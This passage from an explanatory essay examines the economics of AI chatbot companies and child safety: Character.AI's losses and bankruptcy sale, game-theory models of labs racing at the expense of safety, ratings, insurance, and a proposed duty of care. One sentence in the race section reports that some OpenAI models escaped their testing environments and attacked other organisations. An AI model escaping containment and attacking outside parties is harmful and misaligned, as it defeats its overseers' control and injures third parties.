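| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Subscriptions, best month | 2.8 |
| All revenue, best month | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

In its best month, Character.AI took in about half of what it was spending on computing in 2025. The ban on minors can explain only a little of this loss. State attorneys general say that minors hold 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts. If minors supplied a tenth of revenue, losing them all would have cost at most about $530,000 a month. If they used the service heavily enough to supply a quarter, it would have cost $1.3 million, still a small part of the loss.

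The filings attribute the bankruptcy partly to legal costs, but Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have similar costs but could keep raising money, while Google and Meta could draw on advertising. Competition may therefore have contributed to Character.AI's failure by giving users well-funded alternatives. That would explain the company's finances, but not anything it did to protect or harm children.

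The sale of Character.AI's app led to a dispute over users' conversations. In November a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs, offered $10 million for the app and its user data. Harrison Dupré reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale, and that the judge made Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)).

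The court will hear both sales on 7 and 8 December. The terms bar the transfer of under-18 users' accounts and data to the buyer, which protects children Character.AI has identified as minors but not those who gave a false age. The auction favored the highest bidder, and the promise about children's data came during a bankruptcy in which 42 states were objecting.

### Does a race to build AI crowd out safety?

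Companies also decide how long to test a model before releasing it. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that two employees had warned executives about inadequate security around OpenAI's models. The executives replied that tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. Some models later escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. Pressure from a rival would show up in release dates, but a release date isn't proof of rivalry, since companies without competitors have deadlines too.

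OpenAI warns in its Charter against "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes that passage and proposes that the leading companies work together on safety research. But rivals who cooperate may also agree to do less, as German carmakers did when they settled on smaller emissions tanks.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by the political economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models such a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides its limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of being first, which is worth a great deal. Safety makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic but slows its arrival. A catastrophe hurts every company, whoever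 caused it.

A simpler game, with made-up numbers, shows why more companies means less safety. Suppose n companies each have one unit of resources, and company i spends a share sᵢ of it on speed. Its chance of being first is sᵢ/S, where S is everybody's speed added together. If it is first, the chance of catastrophe is sᵢ. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every company 1. Company i can then expect

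(sᵢ/S)(1 − sᵢ) − (s₁² + … + sₙ²)/S.

No company can do better by changing only its own share when all of them choose

s = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

| Companies | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | What each company can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 |

An extra competitor makes each company more likely to lose, so each moves some resources from safety to speed. With five companies, each expects to be worse off than if nobody built AGI. But quitting would be worse still, with an expected payoff of −0.29, because the company would still face the other four's 29% chance of catastrophe and have no chance of the prize. The Chicago paper finds a similar cut-off, a critical market size above which companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

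Giving each company more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe below that cut-off but raises the risk above it. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain (in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). If one company convincingly commits to caution, its rivals should slow down too, and a government project that puts safety first could have the same effect.

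The model has no data behind it and depends heavily on the size of the prize for being first. If followers catch up within months, as Goldstein and Salib argue, that prize would be smaller and the race less desperate. The model also fits catastrophes better than crisis support. Its companies have some reason for caution because they all suffer if anyone fails, but a suicide after a conversation with ChatGPT doesn't harm Google. The limit on resources still applies to crisis support, since engineers hurrying to release the next chatbot can't spend the same week on how it replies to a suicidal teenager.

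*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is more hopeful about restraint between two companies. In its model, the safe level of AI ability rises steadily over time, and each company can race ahead of it or pause. The leader may stop at a chosen distance above the safe level and wait until either safety or its rival catches up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds, in a similar model, that companies can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and that restraint is harder to sustain when they can hide what their models can do. By the same reasoning, rivals could more easily hold each other to offering parental controls, which anyone can try, than to running a private test for flattery.

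### Ratings, auditors and insurers

Rivalry might work in children's favour if parents could compare chatbots' safety as easily as their prices. In October 2026 Common Sense Media rated OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". The chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers to a crisis line or a professional in conversations about suicide, eating disorders and losing touch with reality. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the protections weren't working as promised, and Chakarian (2026) covered the failed alerts to parents in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

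Parents could not have learned this from the product's name or feature list. A bad rating gives them a reason to leave, but it helps only if they can find a chatbot that does better and their child agrees to use it. The rating may work mainly by embarrassing the company, as the Gender Shades audit did when Microsoft and IBM improved the software it had named. It is too early to look for that effect because the rating is two months old.

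The evidence that companies copy each other's protections for children is weaker. Google and OpenAI both have child-safety features, but OpenAI introduced its parental alerts after the Raine family's lawsuit. Fear of being sued explains the similarity at least as well as imitation does.

Chatbots are harder for outsiders to audit than social media, because only the user and the company can see a conversation. Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, recalls in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that platforms voluntarily gave researchers access to their data and later withdrew it. Meta closed its public monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024, and X began charging academics up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. An AI company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also shut them out, perhaps when a rival with no evaluators is catching up.

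*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether insurers, who have money at stake, could restrain AI companies. Suppose a companion app with a million users has a 1% chance each year of a $50 million court judgment. An insurer would have to charge at least $500,000 a year. A safeguard that halved the risk but cost $2 million a year would save the company only $250,000 a year in premiums. If the risk grows in proportion to users, the safeguard pays for itself at eight million users, so insurance leaves the users of small apps less protected.

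The insurance paper predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because a safer product is often a better one. It predicts that they will neglect catastrophic risks. Crisis support falls between the two. A bad reply to a suicidal man is an accident of a size that insurers handle every day, but other customers never experience it as a fault in the product.

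State investigations also make such accidents expensive. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a group of states had subpoenaed OpenAI, which was preparing to go public, over possible harm to users. Investors worried about lawsuits may do more to protect vulnerable users than customers who never see the problem.

### Duties that bind every company

If the law required both company A and company B in the earlier example to provide crisis support, users who dislike it could not avoid it by switching from one to the other. Each company would pay its $2 million, or 40 cents a year for each of its five million subscribers. Some companies may welcome such a law. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita suggests that AI companies may call for regulation partly because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

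The United States has no such general duty. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, notes in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them. It adds that companies have kept only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Belli considers the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 the most meaningful rules on AI testing, but both rely mainly on companies assessing themselves. Each company chooses the test, defines what counts as harmful and publishes the result. Food companies in Europe, by contrast, must meet a legal definition of safe food, and national authorities take samples to check.

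Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a *duty of care*, which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harms to minors. Companies would also have to test their products for such harms and publish the results. Families could still sue companies that fell short. The group argues that, under such a law, OpenAI could probably have caught the failures in ChatGPT for Teens before release. That is plausible for the missing crisis referrals, which Common Sense Media found from outside the company.

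The usual objection to requiring safeguards by law is that it protects large companies from new ones. If a safeguard costs $2 million a year, a start-up with 100,000 subscribers must spend $20 of the $50 that each one brings in. With 40,000 subscribers, it must spend all $50. A law meant to protect children could leave them with fewer companies to choose from, and the remaining companies would face less competition from better products.

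Exempting small companies would be a mistake, though, because a newcomer may have the strongest reason to be lenient. New York's new garages became the most lenient on emissions tests once they had several rivals nearby, and Character.AI was also a start-up. Lawsuits alone are a weak threat to a company losing $8 million a month, since it may have no money left by the time a family wins. Testing before release can still protect users if the company later fails.

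Lawmakers can reduce the burden without exempting any company. Reasonable care depends on what a company can foresee, so a firm selling spreadsheet software to accountants would have much less to do than one selling AI girlfriends. A public body could also pay once for crisis tests and software that detects suicidal messages, then let every company use them, as a shared fund might do for language recordings. A start-up would still have to build these tools into its product and respond to the results.

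The harder problem is that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge, as Americans for Responsible Innovation warns. The group points to the popularity of apps for romantic and sexual role-play. A national duty would prevent this only if regulators could enforce it against small and foreign apps. It would do little to stop a 15-year-old from running an open-weight model on a home computer.
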